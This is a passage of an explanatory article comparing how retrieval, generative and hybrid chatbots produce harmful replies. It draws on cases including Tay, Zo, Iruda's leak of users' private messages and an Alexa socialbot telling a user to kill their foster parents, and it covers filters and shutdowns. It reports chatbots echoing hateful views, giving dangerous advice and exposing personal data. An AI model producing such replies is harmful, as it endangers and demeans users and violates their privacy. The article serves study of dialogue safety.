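# Retrieval-based and generative dialogue systems: how each produces harmful replies

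## Three ways to produce a reply

A dialogue system is software that holds a conversation with a person, in text or speech. Some complete a task, such as booking a table. Others, which researchers call open-domain systems, chat about whatever the user brings up, so they need a reply to almost any sentence. The survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) sorts open-domain systems into those that pick a reply from an existing set, those that write a new one, and ensembles that do both. Another design, common in today's assistants and search tools, looks up documents and then has a language model write the reply from them.

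All of these designs can produce harmful replies, but the words come from different sources. The source determines what a developer can read before release and what an investigator can find afterwards.

### One message, three routes

The training data of XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft built for Chinese users, includes the message "I have a pain in my stomach." A careless answer to it could hurt somebody.

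A retrieve-and-rank system can only give replies that are already stored in its response pool. A ranker, which may be a trained model or a simple rule, scores these replies against the conversation, and the system returns the best one unchanged. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) lists three candidate replies to the stomach message, with their scores on the scale that Microsoft used to train its ranker. "Exercise is good for your health" got 0 out of 2, "Have you been drinking hot water?" got 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got 2. The scale covers empathy, relevance and how likely the reply is to keep the conversation going, but not whether the user should see a doctor.

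The replies in such a pool are usually sentences that a person once typed to somebody else, about something else. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, describe the typical practice, in which every reply in the training data becomes a candidate. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes an index of message-and-reply pairs that developers crawl from conversations between people, for instance on social networks. The system's log can record which entry it used and the entry's score. If the developers kept the address of the page where they found the entry, they can trace it back to that page.

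A generative system builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time instead of choosing from a pool. The stomach message goes into a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until the procedure picks an end marker. The reply may be a sentence nobody has written before. It may be sympathetic or give dangerous medical advice, and no one can list all the possible replies in advance.

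A generative system produces words using the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Roller and colleagues trained their models on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit before refining them on smaller sets of conversations. The log of such a system can record the conversation, the finished reply and the probability of each token, but it doesn't show which Reddit comments made the reply likely.

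A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, before it writes a reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the design and used a copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words, as the corpus. For the stomach message, a RAG system might fetch a few passages on indigestion or appendicitis and add them to the language model's input. The model then writes the reply token by token, as before.

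Generating a reply from retrieved passages leaves a better record than plain generation does. The developer can log the passages, and a person can read them and replace any that are wrong or out of date. But the reply can also contain material that is not in the passages. On one standard test, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on those questions. Some of the passages may have held clues, but the rest had to come from model knowledge, meaning what a language model can state from its training alone. When the same team had the system write quiz questions, the passages mattered for the first word of a book title, and after that the model seemed able to finish the title without them. Those completions were correct,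 but model knowledge can also supply a wrong or harmful sentence that the list of passages will not explain.

### Mixed designs

Developers often combine retrieval and generation because the two fail in different ways. Weston, Dinan and Miller (2018) found in *Retrieve and Refine* that retrieved replies were either engaging or completely off the point, since a retrieval model cannot adjust a sentence to the conversation. Generative models tended to produce short, empty sentences such as "I don't know".

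Their remedy was to run the two in sequence. A retriever picks a stored reply, and a generator receives it as extra input and writes the final version. The generator sometimes copied the stored reply, sometimes used part of it, and sometimes ignored it. Small edits caused the most trouble, and when the generator changed only a word or two, it made mistakes more often than not. In a stored line about somebody who broke their nose "trying to peak in on a jazz concert" (the misspelling is original), it replaced "peak" with "glacier". Weston and colleagues therefore added a rule that the system outputs the stored reply exactly if more than 60% of the words overlap. That error is harmless, but it shows why a review of the stored replies does not cover what a system might say after editing them.

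Other sequences rely on the generator to different degrees. Song, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Two are Better than One*, fed a retrieved reply to a generator, then ranked the candidates again with the generated reply included. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) describes a more cautious pipeline, Retrieve-fail-Generate, in which the generator answers only when the system rejects the stored replies it has selected. Most of the conversation uses stored replies, for the stated reason that developers can control the list of candidates.

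XiaoIce used retrieval and generation in parallel. For each message, one search could return up to 400 replies from a store of past conversations and another up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news, while a neural generator wrote up to 20 more. A single ranker scored all the candidates, and the system picked one at random from those above a threshold. If there was no valid reply, for example because the user's message contained improper content, XiaoIce used one supplied by its editors. Human judges gave the lowest score to 23.1% of replies from retrieval and generation combined, compared with 35.0% from retrieval alone and 66.6% from the generator alone.

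It also obscures who or what wrote a reply. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. These presumably included lines that the neural generator had written earlier, so a stored sentence in a system like this may not have a human author.

A system can also rank replies that it generates itself, rather than replies from an existing pool. Roller and colleagues describe a method called sample-and-rank, in which a generator writes several complete replies to the same message and the system keeps the one with the highest probability. Every candidate is new, so nobody has read any of them beforehand.

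### What counts as a harmful reply

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) divides harmful replies into three scenarios. In one, the instigator effect, the system itself produces the harmful content. The paper's best-known example is Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. In 16 hours Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets. Some were racist, sexist or antisemitic, including a reply that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft then took it offline.

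Tay is famous but poorly suited to comparing designs, because Microsoft never published its full design. The company declined to discuss how it wrote the algorithm, according to NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that Microsoft identified the training material only as "public data", along with text by professional comedians. Tay used prepared replies for a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold, so at least part of the system relied on stored text.

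Outsiders disagree about the rest. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) treats Tay as learning software, which changes as people interact with it, so its developers cannot be confident of how it will behave. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that Tay did not learn from conversation at all and that users dictated sentences for it to repeat. Dictation accounts for many of the offensive tweets, but not all. The dispute matters for comparing designs because an engineer could match a dictated sentence to the tweet that contained it, whereas a learned sentence might draw on thousands of tweets.

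The yea-sayer effect covers replies that go along with something harmful the user wrote. Dinan and colleagues also name it after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that echoed users' own phrases. They cite a test of Zo, Microsoft's replacement for the chatbot Tay. When the tester wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women" and a sad face.

In the impostor effect, the system gives unsafe advice in a situation that calls for an expert. In one experiment, a participant told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking the painkiller OxyContin for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri replied that it had set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean drinking was fine until ten, a misunderstanding the researchers judged potentially fatal.

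Siri's sentence only confirmed an alarm and gave no medical advice, so it does not fit the 2021 definition well. In *SAFETYKIT*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) later widened the impostor effect to cover any false impression of a system's nature or capabilities that could lead to harm. They also tested Kuki, a chatbot that works largely by scripted rules, and found that it could also produce unsafe language.

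Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who hears it. Alana, a socialbot (a system for open-ended spoken chat) from Amazon's Alexa Prize contest, read out a *Washington Post* item which stated that Santa Claus was definitely dead. Dinan and colleagues count this as instigation if the listener is a child, so a reply can be harmful even when its text comes from a reputable source.

Better source text helps mainly against the instigator effect. Dinan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model produced less offensive language after training on filtered data, but still responded inappropriately to abuse. They argue that preventing the yea-sayer and impostor effects requires a system to recognize that the situation is dangerous.

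### Harm that depends on context

No reviewer would remove "I agree with you!" from a list of stored replies, but it is a harmful answer to a hateful statement. This problem can be called context-dependent harm. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines it strictly, as a reply that is safe alone but unsafe given what the user has just said. The paper's example is "I think so" in answer to a racist generalization. An insult that would be offensive in any conversation falls outside the definition, even if the context makes it worse.

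Sun and colleagues used the distinction in DiaSafety, a collection of about 11,000 message-and-reply pairs. Annotators first judged each reply without seeing the message, then rejudged the replies that passed with the message visible. Existing detection tools did badly on these pairs. The team also trained its own detector and used it to check several generative chatbots, all of which had more trouble with context-dependent harm than with plainly offensive language.

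The invitation to "come and talk" that scored so well in XiaoIce's training data has the same weakness. It is a kind reply to a bored user, but it could delay somebody with appendicitis in getting to the hospital. A reviewer who saw only the stored sentence would have no reason to object to it.

For anyone responsible for a dialogue system, the choice of design therefore depends on three questions. Can someone check the text in advance, along with the conversations in which it might appear? Can someone trace a harmful reply to a stored line, a document or the model's training? Can the developer stop the harmful text from recurring in later conversations, whether in the same words or different ones?

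## Choosing a stored reply

The developer of a retrieve-and-rank system can read the stored replies in advance, but not the conversations in which they will appear. The ranker selects a reply for each conversation. It is usually trained only on which replies people have tended to give to which messages, so its scores do not account for safety unless the developer adds it.

### From the pool to the reply

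Before anyone talks to the system, a neural network called an encoder turns each stored reply into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The developer does this once and keeps the vectors alongside the replies.

When a user sends a message, a second encoder turns the conversation so far into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the first number in this vector by the first number in a reply's vector, the second by the second, and so on, and adds up the results. This total, called the dot product, is the reply's score. The system may then discard every reply that scores below a threshold and use a fallback, such as a stock sentence, if none are left. If any replies remain, it outputs the highest-scoring one word for word.

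Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a user writes, "I stopped taking my heart pills last week and I feel great." The encoder turns this into (1, 2), and the pool contains three replies.

| Stored reply | Vector | Score against (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Good for you, keep it up!" | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 |
| "You know your own body best." | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 |
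| "What music do you like?" | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |

The system answers, "Good for you, keep it up!", which encourages a heart patient to stay off their medication. The same reply would be pleasant for somebody who has taken up running. A threshold of 2.4 would not block this reply, because it scores 2.5.

Suppose the developer hears about this and deletes the sentence. Without a threshold, the system now answers, "You know your own body best," which is just as dangerous. With a threshold of 2.4, the system uses its fallback because that reply scores only 2.3. This outcome is better, but only by luck. A threshold removes replies that fit the conversation poorly, and the second dangerous reply happened to fit slightly less well than the first. If it had scored 2.45, the user would have seen it. Deleting the sentence also takes a good answer away from the runner.

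### What the score measures

Engineers call this pair of encoders a dual encoder, or bi-encoder, and train both halves together on messages and the replies people gave to them. The encoders also need examples of wrong replies, known as negatives. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes an easy way to get them, which Google used for Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails.

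Google collected about 300 million pairs of emails and replies and trained the encoders on them in small batches. In a batch of 50, each email's own reply is the right answer, and the other 49 replies are used as negatives. Since the encoders process emails and replies separately, one matrix multiplication produces all 2,500 scores.

The procedure then converts the scores for each email into probabilities. If S(x, y) is the score of reply y for email x, and the batch contains K replies, the formula is:

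P(y | x) = exp S(x, y) / (exp S(x, y₁) + … + exp S(x, y_K))

Training adjusts the encoders to make the true reply more probable by minimizing the average of −log P over the true pairs. If the three replies about the heart pills formed a batch, their scores would give probabilities of about 50%, 41% and 9%. If the person in the original conversation had answered, "You know your own body best," the penalty would be −ln 0.41, or about 0.89, and training would reduce it by raising the score of that reply and lowering the other two. The procedure includes no check on whether the person should have said it.

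A negative, likewise, is a reply that somebody gave to a different message, even if it would also be a good reply to this one. "Have you talked to your doctor?" counts as wrong for the heart patient if it came from another conversation, and a cruel answer counts as right if that is what the person replying to the patient typed.

The usual tests rest on the same assumption. Henderson and colleagues measured how often a model could pick the true reply from a list with 99 random ones. The dual encoder picked it 48% of the time after training with batches of 25, and 52% with batches of 50. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, used ConvAI2, a set of conversations between pairs of people playing assigned characters, and gave the model 20 replies to choose from. Its accuracy rose from 81.0% with 31 negatives in training to 83.3% with 511. A model could get a perfect score on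 either test while repeating every harmful reply in the data.

Commercial goals can make matters worse. Common replies appear more often as negative examples in training, so Google's model learned to score them low and favor long, specific answers. Henderson and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for replies that are likely whatever the email says. Suggestions for the question "Did you manage to print the document?" changed from sentences like "It's printed" to ones like "Yes, I did." The click rate on suggestions rose from 67% to 88% of an earlier version's rate. The change is sensible for email, but short, agreeable sentences fit after almost anything, including a hateful remark, so the same bonus in a chatbot would probably increase context-dependent harm.

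### Scoring the message and the reply together

A dual encoder reduces each reply to a vector without any information about the conversation. A cross-encoder reads the conversation and one candidate reply as one text and produces a single score for the pair. Because it can relate every word in the reply to every word in the conversation, it can in principle detect that the reply "keep it up" refers to going without heart medication.

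Cross-encoders are more accurate than dual encoders. In the ConvAI2 test, with models that Humeau and colleagues had first trained on Reddit, the cross-encoder picked the true reply 87.9% of the time and the dual encoder 84.8%. But cross-encoders are much slower, because the developer can't compute anything about the replies in advance and the whole network has to run once for every candidate. With a pool of 100,000 replies, the dual encoder took 160 milliseconds per message on ordinary processors, while Humeau and colleagues estimated that the cross-encoder would need about 37 minutes. Even on a graphics chip it would take more than four minutes, which is too slow for live conversation with a pool of that size.

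The poly-encoder is a compromise that represents the conversation with several vectors instead of one and weights them differently for each candidate reply, but still computes the reply vectors in advance. The largest version reached 86.8% and took less than a second on ordinary processors.

Another solution uses two passes, in which a dual encoder picks a shortlist and a slower model reorders it. An earlier version of Smart Reply worked this way, but Google later dropped the second pass because an improved dot-product model got just as many clicks on its own. The second pass also has limited safety benefits because the slower model can only choose from the shortlist. Reordering can't prevent a harmful reply if every option encourages the user to stay off their medication.

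A cross-encoder trained on the same pairs of messages and replies still learns to predict what people said. It has more information about the context, but this training does not reward it for using that information to avoid harm. A developer could change that by training it on human judgments of safety, which the ratings used to train XiaoIce's ranker did not include.

### Who fills the pool

The heart patient got a harmful answer from a pool with nothing wrong in it, but other failures occur because the pool itself contains harmful replies. If it contains an insult, the ranker is likely to select it eventually, probably in answer to a hostile message, since insults tend to follow hostile messages in real conversations. Some Alexa Prize socialbots had this problem with comments they quoted from Reddit.

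Removing insults from the stored replies before release is not enough if users can add replies afterwards. SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot, lets users teach it by typing a message and the reply it should give. A schoolchild could enter a classmate's name as the message and an insult as the reply, and the next person to type the name might see the insult.

Cleverbot stores what people type to it and reuses those sentences in conversations with others, so nobody has to teach it deliberately. A bored user might type "Nobody wants to talk to you," which doesn't harm the program but could do real harm as a reply to a lonely user. In both systems, a review before release covers only the replies present at the start, so the developer has to screen new ones as they arrive.

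### Iruda and the private messages

A pool can also contain text that its author never meant strangers to see, even if it is neither offensive nor false. The best-known case is Iruda, also written Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean startup Scatter Lab with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release.

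Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love, a dating app, submitted parts of their conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk and got advice about them. The company trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from the two apps, involving some 600,000 users. It also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a response database, and programmed Iruda to reply with one of them. People chatting with Iruda, a fictional student, were therefore reading messages that real young women had written to people they knew.

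In early January 2021, users complained that Iruda was making vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Kim reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the chatbot also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers belonging to users of the apps. These personal details revealed where the messages had come from.

The two problems need different precautions. A list of banned words can catch some slurs but not a home address, which contains no offensive words. An address is a good answer to "Where do you live?", so a ranker that selects for fit would be likely to choose it. Tracing the reply to its source doesn't undo the damage, because the reply is harmful due to its link to a real person.

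South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on January 12, 2021, and announced its decision on April 28. It found eight violations of the country's data protection law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900). According to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the total was made up of a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million. This was the commission's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The experts it consulted disagreed about the case.

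The central issue was consent. The terms of the two apps mentioned "new service development," and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission decided that nobody could have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would use their private messages. Kim also points out that Scatter Lab had no consent at all from the people at the other end of the conversations.

In another violation, Scatter Lab did not remove or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. According to Jo, the company also collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, used information about people's sex lives without separate permission, and kept data from users who had closed their accounts. It had also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages, which included 22 first names and 34 locations.

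All eight violations concern personal data. The commission punished Scatter Lab for how it obtained and handled the messages, not for Iruda's abuse of minorities. A company that bought the same messages with proper consent could have built an equally abusive chatbot without breaking these rules.

Users then sued Scatter Lab, and on June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favor, finding that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. Scatter Lab had argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymized the data by removing identifying details, and that training the model was scientific research, for which the law requires no consent. The court rejected both arguments, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. It awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, according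 to Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal.

South Korean law has since become more permissive. According to 방 (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*, a legal column, a new exception takes effect on March 9, 2027. It will let companies develop AI with personal data they lawfully collected for another purpose, provided that the commission approves, anonymous or pseudonymized data would not be enough, and the risk of unfair harm to the people concerned is very low. A system that uses people's private messages as replies to strangers would have trouble meeting the last condition.

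Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in 2022 with a generative model, so the chatbot wrote its replies instead of copying them from other people's messages. This removed the most direct way for private messages to reach strangers, but it also gave up a fixed set of replies that somebody could have cleaned. The company now runs zeta, a generative entertainment service. Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026) reports that on November 17, 2026 the company set up a safety team led directly by its chief executive, Kim Jong-yun.

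### Smart Reply's reviewed pool

Google built Smart Reply from private messages too, but with far stricter rules about what could enter the pool. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) report that software first replaced personal names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. Google then kept only the most frequent sentences, a few million in all. Its engineers could inspect only sentences that many different users had written, and Google Research promised that no humans would read users' email.

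The frequency rule excludes many replies, since more than 40% of a sample of 10 million short replies occurred only once. It also protects privacy well, because it keeps replies that thousands of people write, such as "Sounds good", and excludes details that few people write, such as a particular bank account number. A similar rule would have kept most of the addresses and account numbers out of Iruda's database.

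Frequent sentences can still be unsuitable. Kannan and colleagues cite "thanks hon!", which is too familiar for many situations, and "Leave me alone." They doubted that banning words would be enough, since people can be offensive in many ways. Instead, they grouped the sentences by the writer's intent. They began with about 100 groups, such as "thanks," each with a few example sentences. An algorithm added similar sentences to these groups and proposed new groups for those that did not fit. Human raters then checked the top sentences in each group.

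However, the raters were asked whether a sentence's meaning fit its group, not whether the sentence could be harmful as a reply to a particular email. One of the original groups was "i love you," and a rater would be right to approve "I love you" as a member, even though it would be an inappropriate reply to most emails from an employer.

Smart Reply relies on other safeguards for that. Before any replies are ranked, a separate model determines whether to offer suggestions for the incoming email at all. It is supposed to screen out sensitive topics, open-ended questions and mail that needs no answer, and only about 11% of messages get through. Its threshold applies to the message, whereas the 2.4 in the earlier example applied to the reply. A check on the message is more promising for the heart patient because it could stop every stored reply, including those that fit best.

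The user also gets three suggestions and decides whether to send one. This choice matters because the ranker strongly favored positive answers, so a chatbot that sent its top reply to a question about a meeting would say yes. Kannan and colleagues therefore added a rule that puts a negative reply in third place when the top suggestions include a clear yes but no refusal. With this rule, the system might offer "Sure, I'll be there," "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

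### Are human-written replies safe?

In *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World*, Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues discuss chatbots for sensitive areas such as health counseling, which developers usually build with scripts or retrieval. They argue that because people write the sentences, the risk of false or inflammatory statements falls "to almost none." Later they state that these methods carry no risk of exposing users to harmful content, since humans craft the replies carefully. They use this claim as a premise in proposing a new chatbot design and do not set out to test it.

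The claim is not true of human-written text in general. People wrote every message in Iruda's database. The argument assumes that people wrote the sentences carefully for use as replies, but most large pools contain no sentences written that way. Scripts do not guarantee safe replies either, since Kuki is largely scripted and has still given unsafe ones.

The claim is much more plausible for the kind of system that Başar and colleagues want to build. Their experts write all the stored replies and assign each one to a stage of the conversation. The system searches only the replies for the current stage, so it can ask "How many cigarettes do you usually smoke in a day?" only in the stage for which the experts wrote it. This prevents many of the mismatches that occur when a ranker can pick from 100 million sentences on every subject.

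It can't prevent all of them, because users don't keep to the script. Suppose the chatbot asks about smoking and the user replies, "None since Monday, and I've stopped taking my heart pills too." An expert may well have written "Well done, that's a big step!" for this stage, and a search that matches words could easily select it. The design's filter for harmful content checks only the sentences that language models generate, so stored replies go straight to the final ranking. Başar and colleagues expect the ranker, which learns from conversations prepared by experts, to favor suitable answers. It may catch this mistake, but it is trained to predict the next reply, not to detect harm.

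Careful writing makes slurs and insults very unlikely, and it reduces false statements as long as somebody keeps the text up to date. In a small counseling chatbot, the stored sentences themselves may carry almost no risk, but a sentence that is harmless on its own can still be a harmful answer to what the user has just said.

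## The Alexa Prize socialbots

Experts can write every reply for a chatbot that only discusses smoking, but not for one that must chat with strangers about any topic. Amazon asked university students to build this harder kind of chatbot for the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million competition it announced in September 2016. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, who ran the contest for Amazon, describe its first year in *Conversational AI* (2018).

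The goal was a socialbot that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. From May 8, 2017, Amazon connected users who said "let's chat" to one of 15 bots chosen at random, without revealing which team had built it. Afterwards the user could rate the conversation from one to five stars. Amazon's software turned the user's speech into text and the bot's reply into speech, and the student teams built everything in between. Users spent more than 40,000 hours talking to the bots that year.

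The ordinary Alexa assistant was less risky than the socialbots. Human editors at Amazon wrote many of its answers to popular questions, according to *'Kill your foster parents'*, a Reuters report on the contest (Dastin, 2018). The student teams couldn't write answers to everything, so most programmed their bots to search the internet for material.

### Many modules and one ranker

Many teams used a similar design, with several modules that each have a specialty. One might look up news, another answer factual questions, and another apply handwritten rules or run a neural generator. Each module produces a reply to the user's message, and a ranker picks one. Some teams instead used a fixed order, in which the bot tries rules first, then retrieval, and generates a reply only if both fail.

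In a system with a ranker, a harmful reply reaches the user only if a module proposes it and the ranker chooses it. But each added module is another possible source of bad replies. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) notes that MILABOT, from the Montreal institute Mila, had 22 response models. Some selected stored replies and others generated new ones.

MILABOT's ranker learned through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts to get more reward. Each action was a choice among candidate replies, and the reward came from users' ratings. The ranker had to balance the user's immediate satisfaction against the quality of the rest of the conversation. Alana's team, at Heriot-Watt University in Scotland, also trained a ranker on ratings and combined it with a second one that used hand-chosen features.

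User ratings seem a better training target than what people said, which most retrieval systems learn to predict. However, a user gives one rating to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply was at fault. Ratings also depend on the user. Larionov and colleagues, who built the bot Tartan at Carnegie Mellon University, found that people who said they were in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 stars higher, on average, than people who said they were unhappy. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019) reports that Alana's team found ratings too unstable to use as a training target for its ranker. Ratings can also reward harmful replies, because a user who enjoys a cruel joke may well rate the conversation highly.

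Other teams trained their rankers on Reddit threads and counted the next comment as the correct reply. This method has the weakness described in the previous section.

If one of Tartan's scripted dialogues had a reply to the user's message, the bot used it and did not run the other modules. The team saw no need to filter these replies because it had written them for the bot. If no script had a reply, Tartan searched Twitter, news headlines and a collection of everyday conversations. A filter then removed candidates that were inappropriate, irrelevant or very negative, and a set of rules chose among the rest. The filter was stricter with social media posts than with text from verified news sources.

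Tartan's conversations got higher ratings when scripts supplied more of the replies. But when Larionov and colleagues changed Tartan to keep steering users back to its scripts, the ratings fell sharply. They concluded that users wanted more novelty and spontaneity. Teams that wanted to win therefore had a reason to use text they hadn't written themselves, and much of that text came from strangers on the internet.

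### From a Reddit post to a spoken reply

In 2017, an Alexa device told a user, "Kill your foster parents." In a harsh review on Amazon's website, the user called the experience "a whole new level of creepy." People familiar with the matter told Dastin, a Reuters reporter, that Amazon investigated and found that a socialbot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. Dastin's report does not identify the bot, the Reddit thread or what the user had said beforehand.

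The general route is still clear. Somebody wrote the sentence on Reddit, perhaps as a joke or in reply to a question that explained it, and the bot retrieved it. Dastin describes socialbots that looked for a popular post that seemed relevant to the user's last remark, so a mention of family might have been enough for the bot to select it. Amazon's software then read the sentence out in Alexa's voice. A Reddit reader would have seen the username, the thread's title and the surrounding comments, but the Alexa user heard only an instruction to commit murder.

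A simple word list could have stopped it. Sounding Board, the University of Washington bot that won the 2017 contest, also used Reddit posts, but its developers filtered them before adding them to its database. According to Fang, who led the team, they added unpleasant words such as "kill" and "suicide" to a list of swear words. *Sounding Board* (2018), the team's short paper, reports that they also removed phrases that are harmless in themselves but common in insults, such as "your mother." A list that includes "kill" can also remove a fact about *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

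The team also addressed the missing context by choosing forums where a post's title usually makes sense by itself. Sounding Board took fun facts from TodayILearned and amusing thoughts from ShowerThoughts. The team tried ChangeMyView, a debating forum, but dropped it because the posts were too serious, controversial and political for casual conversation. It also discarded posts that had received few votes from Reddit users, but that rule might not have helped here, since a shocking joke can be very popular.

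Amazon's first system for monitoring the bots' replies used a word list. A list of only swear words would have missed the sentence about foster parents. The company was also developing a classifier with a category for violent content, which would have been a more suitable check, but it planned to build this into later contests.

Other incidents were harder to prevent. Alana's team found that its bot became nasty after training on Reddit comments. The team added safeguards to keep it away from risky subjects, but it still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer. The entry was acceptable in an encyclopedia. Another bot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper" that a word list could not reasonably ban. A person familiar with that incident told Dastin that catching such cases with machine learning was "almost impossible."

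The most famous reply, "Kill your foster parents", is one of the easier ones to catch. It would be harmful in almost any conversation, so a developer can find it by checking the stored posts. The description containing "deeper" is closer to context-dependent harm.

### What the error rates count

To measure the bots' quality, Amazon had trained analysts read hundreds of thousands of randomly selected exchanges and mark each reply that was incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The share of marked replies is the response error rate. In the first month the rate ranged from 8.5% to 36.7%, probably because the teams were experimenting. During the semifinals, from July 1 to August 15, 2017, it was between 20.8% and 28.6%. The three finalists had reduced their average to 11.21% by the start of the final.

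A typical conversation with a finalist lasted 11 turns, so at that rate a user would hear about one faulty reply. Most of these were probably harmless. A wrong birth date, an off-topic remark and a racist insult each count as one error, so the finalists' lower rate shows that they gave better replies overall, but not that they gave fewer harmful ones. A team could halve its error rate by making its socialbot stay on topic, without reducing the number of insults.

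The 2018 figures have the same problem. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2018 bots started at about 35% and ended the semifinals nearly a fifth below the rate at a comparable time in 2017. The paper gives that earlier rate as 13.22%, well below the range that Ram and colleagues reported for the 2017 semifinals. It doesn't explain the difference, so the comparison between the two years is unreliable.

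The 2018 analysts also sorted replies into five grades, from poor to excellent. The lowest grade covered replies that made no sense, misunderstood the user, or contained sensitive content, so a drop in poor replies could mean that the bots had become safer or only easier to follow.

Amazon said offensive replies were uncommon but did not give a count. Ram and colleagues write that the frequency of these replies "remained low," and the company told Reuters that such cases were "quite rare" given the millions of people who had used the bots.

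### Filters and shutdowns

In 2017, Amazon tested several classifiers that could check candidate replies before a bot spoke. The best one for profanity was more than 97% accurate and caught 90% of the profane replies, a measure called recall. For racially offensive replies, the best accuracy was 96% and the recall was 70%. For insults, the figures were 93% and 40%.

A filter can be 93% accurate and still miss six out of ten insults (40% recall), because most replies are not insults. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 replies, of which 100 are insulting. If it misses 60 insults and blocks 10 harmless replies, it makes 70 mistakes and is 93% accurate. A filter that never blocked anything would be 90% accurate on the same replies.

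The gap between profanity and insults is not surprising, since most profanity contains recognizable words, while insults can be made of ordinary ones. Ram and colleagues had the same difficulty with word lists, because a long list blocked too many harmless replies and a short, carefully chosen one missed too many offensive ones.

For the 2018 contest, Amazon trained a neural network on far more text. Khatri and colleagues started with a list of about 800 offensive words and sorted internet forums by how often those words appeared. They then used a simpler classifier, trained on a public set of toxic Wikipedia comments, to pick out comments it could label with high confidence. This gave them 10 million sensitive comments and 10 million others without labeling all 20 million by hand.

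On a test set of 6,000 utterances from the contest, the new filter was 96% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the word list alone. Its F1 score, which falls when a filter misses offensive text or flags harmless text, was 95.5, compared with 63.0. It also flagged "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told," which the word list and three other classifiers missed. This kind of filter might therefore have caught Alana's similar news item about the death of Santa Claus.

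Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that an innocent sentence can become offensive in context, but they trained the filter on individual comments, so it did not learn to recognize such cases.

Tartan's developers tried a different shortcut. Reddit gives each comment a controversiality score, so they used four years of comments and scores to train a classifier that would make the bot more careful when a conversation became heated. It was 80% accurate on held-out Reddit data but did not work well in practice, because the scores depended too much on the forum. A comment about PlayStation, for example, could be controversial on a forum for Nintendo fans. The team retrained it on only the more general forums but still could not get a useful classifier.

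When Amazon noticed that a bot had said something offensive, it deactivated the bot. The team received a notification and could bring the bot back after fixing the problem, but any bot that went offline had to stay off for at least six hours. By 2018, Amazon was scanning transcripts for offensive replies. Three people told Dastin that Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive, had himself occasionally ordered staff to shut down a bot.

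Shutting down a socialbot after a harmful reply protects only later users. If the bot had quoted a post from its database, the team could delete the post and search for similar ones. If a model had generated the reply, the team had to change the model or add a filter, because there was no stored sentence to delete. Rohit Prasad, Amazon's head scientist for Alexa, told Reuters in 2018 that the company was "mostly reacting at this stage."

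### When filters block too much

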